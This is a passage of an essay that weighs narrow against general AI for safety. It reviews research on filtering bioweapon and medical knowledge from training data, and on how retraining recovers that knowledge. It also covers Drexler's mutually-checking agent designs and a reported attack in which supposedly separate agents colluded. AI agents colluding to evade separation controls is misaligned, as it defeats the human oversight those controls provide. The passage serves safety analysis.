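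The language-model comparisons are not controlled tests. The olympiad sets new problems every year, and Gemini Deep Think benefited from another year's progress. GPT-4 needed elaborate prompting to get its score. With equal resources, a specialist might still have won. But hospitals and companies choose among the products that exist, and these results suggest that a specialised product can quickly fall behind the next general one.

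AlphaZero also shows that a broad method can produce narrow systems. Its developers trained a separate network for each game, so the one trained for chess could not play Go. A safety rule could allow narrow systems like these while banning a single agent that does everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that many apparently general models are specialised inside, because they send different questions to different parts of the network. That may explain why the models work well, but it makes little difference to safety. An AI with a thousand specialised parts, and a reliable way to choose among them, still has broad abilities for anyone who uses it or has to stop it. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" they want would also tend to widen an AI's abilities rather than limit them for safety.

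Specialized models have a clearer advantage in cost. Drexler's update cites research in which small models beat much larger ones at particular tasks. But the small models learned from reasoning written by a large language model, so somebody had to build the broad model first.

### Removing dangerous subjects from the training data

Developers can also build a broad model and try to keep it from learning about one dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained one on the full collection of text. For the others, they first used an automatic filter to remove documents that might teach the model about biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, including many harmless ones.

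The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions about related biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading were not noticeably worse.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Training them on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject, but this had no clear benefit and sometimes raised the models' test scores.

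Protection that lasts up to 10,000 steps is weaker than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for such an attack would now cost very little, though the attacker would also need suitable text and some skill at training models.

The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Filtering had narrowed what they knew but not their ability to work with new information, which is what makes a mind general. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, blocked answers from the passage. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not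 need the model's help. That is reasonable for a quiz question, but less so for an agent that could read hundreds of papers and work out which ones matter.

Other experiments give a better idea of how separate subjects are. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from short passages. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from brief quotations in English web pages.

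Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model has to understand a subject to recognise it.

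So medical knowledge is easier to separate from biology than one might expect, at least in small models. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from these experiments whether a much more capable model could work out the missing medical knowledge from the biology it had kept.

Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data of specialised protein models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins they improved only 36% as much, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Most of this shortfall came from one family of viruses, and for some others the filter made almost no difference.

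Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and took little compute, although larger models needed more. This is probably because viral proteins follow much the same chemistry as other proteins, so the filtered models had already learned most of what they needed.

Better methods may make a model's ignorance last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) withheld medical text from a model with a billion parameters and also repeatedly adjusted it during training to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they would have needed after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but 20 times a small amount of text may still be within an attacker's reach.

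Developers who filter training data also have to decide what belongs to a subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, which left the biology in articles on medicine and chemistry. A strict filter also removed those articles and ones on the Earth and the environment, so the model lost a lot of useful knowledge. The researchers got a better trade-off by steering what the model learned about biology into one part of the network and then deleting that part. A developer could use this approach to make two versions of a model from a single training run and give the complete one only to trusted users.

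### Could people keep the specialists apart?

Narrow systems may become general when combined. Kilov argues that millions of modules that each excel at one thing would amount to a general intelligence, because human expertise is largely a collection of separate skills. Von Wendt accepts that interacting narrow AIs might come to resemble an AGI and start pursuing power.

Drexler's answer is to design the collection so that its members check one another. Several AIs with different knowledge would compete to propose solutions, and others would compete to find faults in them. If the critics kept no memory from one case to the next, they would have little chance to collude. He concludes that people can "readily" avoid collusion among such systems.

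The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's supposedly separate agents worked together, makes that word look optimistic. Most of the agents ran on the same model and nobody had set them to criticise one another, so the attack wasn't a full test of Drexler's safeguards. Those safeguards might have worked, but they depend on keeping agents separate, which a leading AI company tried and failed to do.

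Something also has to decide which specialist should do what. In a hospital, that means understanding the patient's request, dividing up the work and noticing when the radiology and pharmacy systems disagree. In his update, Drexler predicts that the services which interpret people's wishes and coordinate other models will come to work much like general agents. He expects them to be easier to inspect and correct than one large agent, because people can see what passes between the parts. This advantage is real, but it would disappear if there were too many messages for anyone to read.

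### What buyers want

Companies may also prefer AI that works alone to narrow, supervised tools. If an AI drafts a report in five minutes and an employee needs half an hour to check it, an AI the company trusts to work alone saves that half hour every time, so the company is constantly tempted to stop checking. Aguirre thinks the largest companies want AGI because it could replace workers instead of helping them, and would give its owners a share of the roughly $100 trillion the world economy produces each year.

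Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offered no compelling value beyond what a set of services could provide. He still thought so in 2023, but by then he expected people to build general agents anyway. Aguirre replies that societies have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before, such as the genetic engineering of humans. His plan needs governments to cooperate, since a country that limited only its own companies would leave the market to companies elsewhere.

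Autonomy is probably the easiest of Aguirre's three properties for a buyer to add. Training a broad and highly capable model takes an enormous amount of hardware, which inspectors could find, but turning a finished model into an agent can take an afternoon of programming. A ban on combining all three properties would therefore have to cover what users do with a model as well as what developers sell, or else restrict the model's breadth and competence before release.

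### Narrow tools in the wrong hands

Even if AI were kept narrow, that would do little to stop people from misusing it, as the software that proposed nerve agents showed. Von Wendt acknowledges this but argues that narrow AI usually needs people to choose the problem and apply the results, so controlling it means controlling those people. He thinks this is difficult but probably possible. Drexler expects irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry humans to be the main threat in any case.

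Specialised models can be harder to control than general ones. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers usually let anyone download biological models, which are also smaller than the leading AI systems and so easier to train, share and modify. Once someone has downloaded a protein model, its developer can't cut off their access, whereas Anthropic could close the accounts of the hackers who used Claude.
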